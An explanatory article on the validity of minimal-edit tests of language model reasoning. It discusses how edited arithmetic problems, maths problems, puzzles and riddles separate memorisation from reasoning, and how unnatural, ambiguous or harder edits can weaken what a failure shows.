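# Validity problems in minimal-edit tests of language model reasoning

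## What minimal-edit tests are and what makes one valid

A minimal-edit test checks how a language model arrives at its correct answers. The tester takes a question that the model answers correctly (the *original item*), changes only a few words, numbers or symbols, or adds one clause, and then asks the model the new version (the *edited item*). If accuracy falls, the tester may conclude that the earlier success did not come from reasoning about the question. Researchers have run such tests on arithmetic word problems, programming exercises, logic puzzles, letter-string analogies and stories about what a character believes.

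Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. For *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) made eight edited versions of each question and tested 25 models on them. GPT-4, the most accurate model, solved 93.25% of the original questions and 85.58% of the edited ones, a relative drop of 8.23%. Human annotators' accuracy rose slightly, from 96.77% to 98.75%.

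An average like this hides changes in both directions. GPT-4 solved both items in 81.54% of the pairs, so by subtraction it got only the original right in about 11.7% and only the edited item right in about 4.0%. Some researchers count only the first kind of change. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, call it a "flip" and report flips on 28.8% to 45.1% of 677 GSM8K problems for three small models.

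One-way counts pick up noise as well as the effect of the edit. If a model has a 90% chance of solving any item on any attempt, and a tester reruns only the items it solved the first time, unchanged, it will miss about one in ten. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model, even though the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, was set to zero. Those tasks involved writing code for whole projects, where one early difference can grow, so results on a two-line sum probably vary less. Before attributing the whole drop to the edit, a tester needs either a second run of the original item or a *control edit*, a change of similar size and form that leaves out the feature under test.

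### One problem, five edits

Here is an invented problem: "Maria has 4 boxes of pencils, with 6 pencils in each box. She gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does Maria have now?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. The table shows five edits to this problem.

| Edit | Change to the problem | Correct response | What the tester wants to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Maria becomes Tomasz | 19 | Whether success depends on a detail with no bearing on the sum |
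| New numbers | 7 boxes, 8 pencils in each, 9 given away | 47 | Whether the model calculates or recalls a stored answer |
| Distractor clause | After the first sentence: "Two of the boxes are blue." | 19 | Whether the model can leave out a number it does not need |
| Reversed relation | "Her brother gives her 5 pencils." | 29 | Whether the model follows the stated relation or the usual pattern |
| Deleted fact | "with 6 pencils in each box" disappears | A remark that the number per box is missing | Whether the model notices that the question has no answer |

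Changing the name, changing the numbers and adding the distractor clause are *answer-preserving edits*, because either the answer or the method for finding it stays the same. Reversing the relation and deleting the fact are *answer-changing edits*, because the old answer or method no longer works.

Edits that change the numbers do not always belong to the answer-preserving group. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which uses harder mathematics problems, separates simple edits, which leave the line of reasoning intact, from hard ones, which break it. One of its hard edits makes a key number so large that the solver can no longer feasibly check every case and has to derive a general formula. Even Maria's problem stops making sense if she gives away 30 pencils, because the arithmetic gives −6.

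Answer-changing edits need more careful scoring because the typical failure is a well-written answer to the original problem. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, swapped words such as "max" and "min" in programming problems and ran the models' code against the tests for the *original* problem. Code that passed had ignored the edit. They counted code that failed as adapted, and report that 54% of the answers adapted. But broken code also fails the old tests, and the models already failed roughly 8 to 15% of the unedited problems, so 54% is better read as an upper limit on adaptation.

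When the edit deletes a necessary fact, no number is correct, so the tester must judge whether the reply points out the gap. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model grade such replies on a four-point scale, from 0 for a confident answer to 1 for naming the problem. The four models tested reliably noticed missing information but did badly on impossible premises like Maria's 30 pencils, where they tended to compute an answer anyway.

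### Which shortcuts an edit can catch

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar items without the reasoning the tester wants to measure. It often exploits an *annotation artifact*, an unintended pattern that predicts the answer and comes from how people wrote the dataset. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that in DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the most frequent answer to questions beginning "How many" is 2. A model that always answered "2" to such questions would get some right without reading the passage.

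A model could solve Maria's problem by at least two shortcuts, and different edits expose them. It might have stored the answer 19 along with the story. It would then still answer correctly with the new name or the blue boxes, but fail on the new numbers. Or it might multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. That rule gives the correct answer, 47, on the new numbers, but a wrong answer, 22, on the version with the blue boxes. It also gives 19 when the brother hands pencils over, where the answer should be 29. Only this reversed relation exposes both shortcuts, and a third rule might handle that edit too, such as adding when "her" follows "gives".

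Gardner and colleagues hold that minimal-edit tests have only negative predictive power. A failure can show that a model answers some questions near a given item incorrectly, but a pass cannot confirm that it answers all of them correctly, because nobody can write every nearby question.

### Three conditions on the edited item

Whether a failure reveals even that much about reasoning depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The validity of a minimal-edit test depends on whether the edited item meets three conditions, any one of which can fail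 while the other two hold.

*Naturalness* is whether the edited item reads like something a person would write or ask. Suppose a script that picks replacement names at random changes "Maria" to "Gravel", producing "Gravel has 4 boxes of pencils." Only the name has changed, and every competent reader still answers 19, but nobody would write that sentence. A model that gets this item wrong may be having trouble with a common noun used as a name, which few people would count as trouble with subtraction. Published edits can be unnatural too. In one GSM-Plus problem, a woman bakes muffins for her friends every day with four of her ducks' eggs, and an edit that lengthens the numbers changes the four eggs to 400.

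*Answer validity* is whether competent readers of the edited item arrive at the answer that the tester scores as correct. Suppose the tester adds the sentence "She is keeping 2 of the boxes for her sister" to Maria's problem. The tester regards it as a distractor, because Maria still has the boxes, and scores 19 as correct. Some readers will assume the two boxes no longer count as Maria's, subtract 12 more pencils and answer 7. The added sentence is natural and is the only change to the original, but the answer key is unreliable because readers can reasonably disagree about the answer.

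*Isolation* is whether the edit changes only the feature that the tester claims to examine. An edit might give Maria 14 boxes of 48 pencils and have her hand over 85. The text reads normally and the answer is clearly 587. But a tester who wants to detect recalled answers has also made the multiplication harder, so a model that understands the problem could still get 14 × 48 wrong. Bean and colleagues advise testing such side skills separately, which here would mean asking the model to calculate 14 × 48 − 85 without the word problem.

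The three conditions overlap. For example, replacing a name with an odd one arguably makes two changes, the new name and its oddness, and so fails the isolation condition. Separating the conditions is useful mainly because the remedies differ: asking people whether the text reads normally, asking people to solve it, and running a control edit.

How often edits go wrong depends a good deal on who makes and checks them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write their edited items and then found distractors that altered the answer, invalid questions, wrong answer keys, unrequested changes, and questions harder than grade-school level. The first three are failures of answer validity and the other two of isolation. Their human annotators revised 18.85% of the items. None of the five faults concerns whether the text sounds like a person wrote it, so edited items could pass this inspection and still read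 strangely. Golsefid instead used automatic language-model checks, one for whether the edited text still implies the original and another for whether the added material is irrelevant. Such checks scale to thousands of items (4,473 in that study, from 100 original problems), but they do not establish what a human reader would answer.

### How strongly a failure counts

A tester who sees a model fail an edited item is weighing two explanations of the earlier success, a shortcut and the intended reasoning. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

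P(failure | shortcut) / P(failure | intended reasoning)

The numerator is the probability that a model using the shortcut fails the edited item, and the denominator is the same probability for a model that reasons as intended. This ratio applies the law of likelihood, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Under this law, evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much.

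A hypothetical example shows how much a bad edit can weaken the inference. Suppose a model that uses a shortcut fails a clean edit 50% of the time, and a model that reasons soundly fails it 5% of the time through ordinary slips. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so a tester who started at even odds should put the probability of a shortcut at about 91% after seeing a failure. Now suppose the edit is ambiguous, like the boxes kept for a sister, and sound reasoners give the "wrong" answer 40% of the time. If the shortcut user's failure rate stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and a failure raises the tester's probability from 50% to only about 56%.

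A breach of isolation also raises the denominator of the ratio, because sound reasoners now fail due to the long multiplication. Unnatural text may raise both the numerator and the denominator, and the net effect is hard to guess without data on how people handle such text.

The size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to how strongly a failure indicates shortcut use. An edit that causes 5% of shortcut users and 0.5% of sound reasoners to fail also has a ratio of 10, although it barely changes average accuracy. The ambiguous edit above causes far more failures, but each one is much weaker evidence of shortcut use.

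Adding more items doesn't necessarily help either. Ten independent failures at 1.25 each multiply to about 9.3, roughly as much evidence as one clean failure, but ten items made from the same faulty template are not independent. A reader who takes the sister's boxes as gone in one story will probably do so in the next nine.

With the clean edit, a sound reasoner passes 95% of the time and a shortcut user 50%, so a pass favours sound reasoning by a factor of only 1.9. This is a milder version of Gardner and colleagues' point about negative predictive power, and it is consistent with the warning in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

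The numerator of the ratio also poses a problem, because "the model uses a shortcut" covers several hypotheses, and the probability of failure can differ greatly between them. In Maria's problem, a model that had stored the answer 19 would almost certainly fail on new numbers, while one that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third would almost certainly pass. Some statisticians refuse to compute likelihoods for such combined hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A tester can avoid the problem by naming the suspected shortcut before choosing the edit.

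### Where researchers disagree

Researchers who accept all of this still read the results in three ways. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) argues that testers should start out sceptical and give a telling failure on a trivially altered item more weight than a good average. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) in effect replies that many failures come from *auxiliary task demands*, the skills an item requires besides the one being tested. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) consider it common for work on language models to overlook these demands. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) treat inconsistency across wordings as a fault worth measuring,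 whatever it implies about reasoning.

Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and their critics is about how often a sound reasoner would fail the edited item, which is partly an empirical question. The answer depends on whether the people and programs that write the edits remove unintended cues or introduce new ones, and on whether ordinary readers find the edited text natural and give the answer in the key. For arithmetic problems, it also depends on whether an added clause is really irrelevant, and on whether accuracy drops after the numbers are changed because the model had been recalling answers or because the new sums are harder. A model that fails a letter-string analogy in a reordered alphabet may have missed the analogy or lost count of the letters. A model that fails an altered story about a false belief may have made a mistake in any of the several inferences the story requires.

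## The view that failing an edited question shows missing reasoning

Some researchers hold that when a model solves a question and then fails a slightly edited version, the failure is more informative than the success. Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made this argument in 2023 after finding that small changes to stories about a character's beliefs led GPT-3.5 to wrong answers. The argument applies equally to arithmetic or logic puzzles.

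### Starting from doubt

Ullman argues that a tester should start with a strong presumption that the model lacks the ability, rather than giving the two possibilities equal odds. The reason is that people see faces in clouds and ascribe mental states to the wind, so someone reading fluent answers about a character's beliefs will tend to credit the model with more understanding than the answers support.

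Several independent passes can overcome a tester's initial doubt. In the earlier hypothetical example, a pass on the clean edit multiplied the odds of sound reasoning by 1.9. A tester who starts with a 10% probability that the model reasons soundly would need four such passes to raise it above 50%. But a model that has memorised one familiar question may well have memorised similar ones, in which case later passes add very little evidence.

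Ullman's case against averages rests on the same problem. A machine might answer 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fail completely on 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but a memorised table would produce the same 100 correct answers as a general method for multiplying, and only the long product would distinguish the two. A person who knows the method might also get 213 × 261 wrong without paper, so the kind of error matters. An answer of 55,583, one digit away from the correct 55,593, suggests a slip in carrying out a method, while an answer of 4,000 suggests there was no method.

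Defenders of a model can usually find an excuse for a single failure, such as that the character in the story forgot what her friend told her. Ullman prefers one simple explanation for all the failures, that the model has not learned to reason about beliefs. This preference is reasonable when the alternative is a separate excuse for each failure. It is weaker against a single rival explanation that also covers many failures, such as that the edited items are harder.

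Ullman also cautions against treating future passes as proof of reasoning. If a systematic set of variations were published, developers could train on it, and the next model might answer the test items correctly without reasoning about any of them. Ullman thinks one could reasonably doubt the abilities of a model that passed every test while trusting the same tests with children, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. This position is hard to overturn with test results alone, because someone who holds it can count failures against a model without counting passes in its favour.

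### The robustness premise

Failure on an edited item is evidence about reasoning only if a solver that reasons soundly would still answer correctly after the edit. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) state this premise in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They expect a solver that uses robust abstract reasoning to do about as well on variants that test the same abilities as on the original problems, and one that relies on shortcuts or similarity to its training data to do substantially worse. They apply the premise to people as well as models, and tested both on analogy problems with unfamiliar changes, such as reordered alphabets. The human scores give some idea of how large a decline to expect from a solver that can do the task.

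The premise is specifically about "robust" reasoning. A solver might reason properly through familiar problems but make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Its score would fall even though it had used no shortcut, so a decline shows a lack of robustness more directly than a lack of reasoning. To show that a model wasn't reasoning, holders of this view need evidence of what it did instead.

### When the old answer comes back

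An edit that changes the correct answer can provide evidence that a model is recalling the original answer. In the version of Maria's problem where her brother gives her 5 pencils, the correct answer is 29. General difficulty could lead a model to answer 27, 31 or any other number. If it answers 19, the answer to the original problem, that suggests recall. An edit that leaves the correct answer at 19 cannot provide this evidence, because a recalled 19 and a calculated 19 look the same.

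Suppose that a shortcut user repeats the old answer in four out of five failures, and a sound reasoner does so in only one out of ten. A repeated old answer then has a likelihood ratio eight times as high as failure alone. For the clean edit in the earlier hypothetical example, the ratio rises from 10 to 80. Even if the edit made the problem so hard that failure alone had a ratio of only 1.25, a repeated old answer would have a ratio of 10.

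The "one in ten" figure is the weak point, because someone skimming Maria's problem might expect her to give pencils away, subtract, and get 19 without having seen the original. A tester therefore needs to know how often a model that had not seen the original would give the old answer. *MatheMagic* (2025) includes a baseline of this kind. It changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts answers that would be correct under the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, partly adapted to the new rules but still reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain.

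Some edits put the old answer into the question. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one number in a problem, gives the original answer as a known fact and asks for the hidden number. For example, Maria would have 4 equal boxes of pencils, give away 5 pencils and have 19 left, and the model would have to work out how many pencils each box held. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes wrongly gave the original answer, and took this as a sign of memorisation. But a model that answers 19 here may have copied the number from the question.

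### Old methods on new mathematics problems

A model can also repeat an old method, which is harder to spot than an old answer. *MATH-Perturb*, published in February 2025, looked for both. It took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and included a simple and a hard variation of each. The correct answer changes in both versions, but the original method fails only on the hard one.

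One original problem is to find the range of the function (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1), meaning all the values it can take. The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), the x + 1 cancels, and the function takes every value except 1. In the hard version, the denominator is x. Nothing cancels, and the function takes no values between about 0.17 and 5.83. GPT-4o still looked for a single excluded value and answered that the range was every number except 0.

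Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits and double-checked their own work, and a second annotator independently confirmed each answer. The researchers then reviewed every problem on which the answer key disagreed with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. This review could catch a wrong answer in the key when o1-mini was right, but it would miss a wrong answer that o1-mini also gave.

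The model o1-mini scored 94.27% on the original problems, 94.98% on the simple versions and 78.49% on the hard versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, scored 92.47%, 91.04% and 78.14%. *MATH-Perturb* highlights drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, measured from the simple versions to the hard ones. Measured from the originals, the drops are 15.78 and 14.33 points.

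All of these scores are from early 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the hard problems for the leading models of 2026. Ordinary MATH problems no longer distinguish strong models. Vals AI stopped testing new models for *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard for 500 of these problems, because scores had saturated. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 96.4%, in January 2026.

The *MATH-Perturb* researchers looked for misapplied methods by focusing on problems where a model failed the hard version but had solved the original or the simple one. They compared the wrong solution with the correct ones, looking for signs that the model had ignored a changed condition, reused the old technique or answered the old question. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12.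 In the hard version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts, it got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

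The researchers manually reviewed 20 errors per model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. With so small a sample, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The remaining errors included miscalculations, missed cases and unjustified claims, which one would expect from a solver facing problems that are too hard for it.

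Exact repetition of the old answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on hard problems for 15 of the 18 models. The three exceptions included o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *MATH-Perturb* concluded that simple recitation was not the main cause. Its evidence for recall therefore rests mostly on readers' judgments about which method a wrong solution followed, but a solver who has memorised nothing can produce the same solution by misreading a condition.

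### Are the hard versions simply harder?

*MATH-Perturb* states that its hard versions require deeper understanding and more advanced techniques than the original problems. A good mathematics student who had never seen the originals would presumably also score lower on the hard versions. The fall from 94% to 78% alone therefore doesn't show how much is due to recall of the originals and how much to the added difficulty.

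The simple versions are a better test here because they keep the method and roughly the level of difficulty. The clearest example is MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics. Simple edits cut its accuracy from 32.32% to 7.32% on problems from the part of MATH that developers use for training. On problems from the part reserved for testing, its accuracy rose slightly from only 5.22%. We would expect this pattern if the model were recalling the training problems. On the same training problems, o1-mini's accuracy went from 93.90% to 93.29%, so this kind of memorisation explains almost none of its success.

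The researchers also showed models each original problem and its solution as a worked example before giving them the hard version. The hard problem itself doesn't change, so neither does its difficulty. With the example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved about 20 problems it had failed without it and failed about 17 it had solved. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 41 newly solved and 31 newly failed. The losses fit the idea that familiarity with the original misleads a model. But some answers would change in each direction if the test were rerun unchanged, so the example may not have caused all the losses.

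Zhao and colleagues compared which problems different models failed when the problems were reversed. Across 20 open models and six benchmarks, reversal sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. The problems that a model solved in the original but failed in reverse overlapped much more with those of its own family, such as other Qwen models, than with those of other families. They argue that if only difficulty mattered, different families would fail more of the same problems. Shared training data could explain the clustering, but so could shared weaknesses in algebra.

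Scores on edited questions clearly depend partly on general ability. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to school-level problems cut scores by more than half on average. But models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the modified versions, with a correlation of about 0.72. If success on the originals came only from memory, it is hard to see why it would predict success on versions where that memory is misleading.

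A cleaner comparison would pair each edited problem with another that needs the same reasoning but does not resemble a famous original. If models do equally badly on both, the reasoning is hard for them. If they do better on the unfamiliar one, the resemblance lowers their performance on the edited one. Starting with edits that make a problem easier also helps, because added difficulty is then unlikely to explain a failure.

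### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) edited 25 well-known logic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers, many of them trivial. In one, a man must measure out 4 litres with jugs, but one jug already contains exactly 4 litres. Models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. These models date from October 2024 to May 2025.

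"Phantom recall" is the researchers' name for confidently giving a memorised solution that no longer fits. Their error categories, however, do not count how often this happened. They split a model's reasoning into steps, each with a premise and a conclusion, and sort the steps into five groups:

| Category | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Correct | Correct |
| Deductive failure | Correct | Wrong |
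| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Correct |
| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or earlier finding | None |

Further labels describe what went wrong, such as a premise that distorts the clues, an assumption with no support, or a failure to rule out a wrong candidate. In 50 solutions by five smaller open models, about 46% to 51% of the steps were sound, and deductive and compounded failures together made up roughly 25% to 35%. A recalled solution might produce an unsupported assumption or a distorted clue, but ordinary confusion might too. The researchers extended the analysis with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

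Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability of a collision. The keyed answer is zero. Three leading models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. One model's response explicitly gave that interpretation of the odd phrase, and a careful person might read it the same way.

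In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with a raging fire in the fireplace, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten in three days. The answer key lists the fireplace, but all three models chose the lions, explaining that the animals would be dead or too weak to do harm after three days without food. In the well-known riddle, the lions have gone three *years* without food. The explanation is therefore good evidence that the models were recalling the riddle, even though the debatable key makes the item a poor test of accuracy.

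Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, ran the comparison that *Phantom Recall* lacks. They made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. In one of the original puzzles, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and the proof takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a third version that keeps the easy logic but changes the setting. For example, the chameleons become football fans who switch teams when they meet.

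| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested did better in the new setting. The logic is the same, so difficulty cannot easily explain the gain, and this is probably the best evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes some of the failures. However, there were only 64 puzzles, and o3 solved only about three more of them in the new setting.

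The gain is also smaller than would be expected if recall alone caused the errors. The new setting removed between 15% and 36% of each model's errors, so most remained. Some models may have recognised the old puzzle in its new setting, which would make these figures too low. But language models drafted the new versions and may have made the wording clearer, which would make the figures too high. Human readers of the solutions attributed more of the errors to recall. Of the roughly 39 trivial puzzles that o1 got wrong in the full set, 22 had a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

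### The same test on people and 2026 models

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compared models with people on 30 riddles and on edited versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions, while 100 adults averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the edited versions. Of the models' errors on the edited versions, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

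Fascendini and colleagues also measured recall directly, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the edited version, a reversal that difficulty alone would not predict.

The models answered without extended reasoning and had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results may reflect their first responses more than what they can work out. In *Phantom Recall*, o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved.

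The newest models also differed greatly from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the riddles to 34.6% on the edited versions, and GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 43.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, slightly above the human average. Gemini and Claude had each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, so knowing the old answer evidently does not force a model to repeat it.

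## The view that many failures come from the test

People who know a fact can still fail a question after a one-word edit. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although the biblical story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the first experiments on this "Moses illusion". Participants gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of such questions despite knowing the relevant facts. When the experimenters moved the changed name to the start of the sentence and asked for "true" or "false", the figure fell to 26.5%. Both versions relied on the same knowledge, so the original questions made people look more ignorant than they were.

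Some researchers think language models often fail edited questions because of the test rather than a lack of reasoning ability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a particular test. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats passes without the knowledge, and a very nervous student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept that language models can pass without competence, but seldom consider that they can fail despite having it.

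### Demands unrelated to the ability

Some edits fail the isolation condition because they add an auxiliary task demand, a skill besides the one being tested. Hu and Frank take the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question is confusing or requires remembering too much. They distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but it remains a test of arithmetic. Turning the sum into a story adds a demand, because the child must also understand the story.

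Millière and Rathkopf call a demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Whether a demand is auxiliary therefore depends on what the tester claims to measure. Multiplying 14 by 48 is an auxiliary demand in a test of whether a model understands Maria's story, but not in a test of arithmetic. How much a demand lowers performance also depends on the solver. Keeping count of positions in a reordered alphabet, for example, may be harder for a language model than for a person.

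Hu and Frank looked for the effect of such demands in 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions. Each task came in two formats:

| Ability | Example | Higher-demand format | Lower-demand format |
|---|---|---|---|
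| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more; find the price of the coat | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
| Word prediction | Finish a passage with its last word | Answer a question about which word is likely to come next | Measure the word's probability directly |
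| Grammar | Choose between "that chair" and "that chairs" | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The lower-demand formats are possible because a language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text, and researchers can read these probabilities from an open model without asking it a question.

Models generally did better in the lower-demand formats, and the advantage shrank as models grew. This shrinkage was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In the Pythia family of models, however, the gap stayed roughly constant on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier in the lower-demand formats.

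Guessing may explain part of the gap for analogies. A model with no analogical ability would choose correctly from four options about a quarter of the time, but would almost never write the right digits. The gap would therefore narrow as models improved, even if writing an answer imposed no extra demand. The results for grammar and word prediction are more convincing because both grammar formats offer two choices, and the word-prediction comparison uses probabilities instead of counting right answers.

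Hu and Frank changed how models gave their answers and kept the questions the same. Their experiments show that a demand of the task can hide an ability, but a tester must still show that a particular edit adds such a demand. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from false-belief tests, in which a base model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion.

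If larger models cope better with extra demands, as the finding about size suggests, then those demands are a more plausible explanation for failures in small models than in the leading ones. The largest model that Hu and Frank tested was Llama 2 70B, from 2023. An awkward answer format is unlikely to explain why o1 failed half of the famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues had made trivial.

### Too little computation, or too much memory

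Millière and Rathkopf describe two other ways a model can fail despite having an ability. One is that it may have to answer before doing enough computation. Their example is an experimental model that can refine its internal state any number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The same model, given the same sentence, favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

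If a lack of computation explains failures on edited questions, letting a model reason for longer should help, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompts asking for structured thinking reliably improved results on their edited puzzles but did not close the gap with the originals. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.83% on the edited problems without extended reasoning and 25.06% with it.

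The other cause is interference between two processes inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite research on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A network could develop a general method for these sums and still get new ones wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. Its accuracy on new sums rose only after further training removed the memorised answers.

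This suggests another interpretation of the recalled answers in the previous section. A model that answers 19 when Maria's brother gives *her* the pencils may have a working method that the memorised answer overrides. A sceptic could accept this but argue that a method so easily overridden is not robust reasoning. The two sides would then agree about what happened inside the model but disagree about whether a model must use a method reliably to have an ability, or only have the method.

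### When it is reasonable to use an added fact

Writers normally include a fact because it matters, so a reader who finds an added fact in a problem will look for a way to use it. If the fact has a plausible use, an answer that relies on it may reflect a sensible interpretation of the question rather than a failure to reason.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, apply this argument to stories about beliefs. Someone watching a scene chooses what to attend to, but in a written story the author has already chosen, so every detail seems somewhat relevant. In their example, a character finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the story adds that she cannot smell or taste what is inside. An onlooker would take that for granted, but a reader may wonder why the author mentions it and conclude that the character has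 to rely on the label.

Children learn a similar convention from school mathematics. According to *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), textbooks generally imply that every problem has a solution and that every number in it is relevant. The paper describes an experiment in which 97 first- and second-graders read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and were asked how old the captain was. Of them, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. They had presumably learned the textbook convention, and nobody had warned them that it didn't apply to this problem.

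Language models learn from text that follows such conventions. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue that mathematical writing conveys more than its symbols literally mean. For example, 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3) are equal, but by choosing one form, a writer tells the reader something about what to do next.

In their first experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems from pairs of logically equivalent equations in opposite arrangements. The researchers then asked it to work out the equation behind each problem. Over five sets of 200 pairs, it produced the original arrangement 52% of the time and the opposite one 0.2% of the time. The arrangement evidently influenced the wording of the problems, and GPT-4o could detect this influence.

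The second experiment used ten mathematical rules and proofs from a study of expert mathematicians' expectations about order. Boguraev and colleagues put the steps of each into every possible order and measured the probability that four smaller models assigned to each version. The probabilities clearly favoured the usual order in nine of the ten cases. The exception was a version of the product rule in calculus whose notation had also struck the mathematicians as odd. With the more familiar notation, the probabilities favoured the usual order there too. The results mostly held when the researchers reworded the proofs and replaced the variables with emojis, so memorised text probably does not explain them.

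Boguraev and colleagues suggest that some apparent brittleness in models is really sensitivity to what a writer intends. Their two experiments support the first half of that argument, that models pick up the conventions of mathematical writing. But they did not add irrelevant facts to problems or check whether the conventions led to wrong answers.

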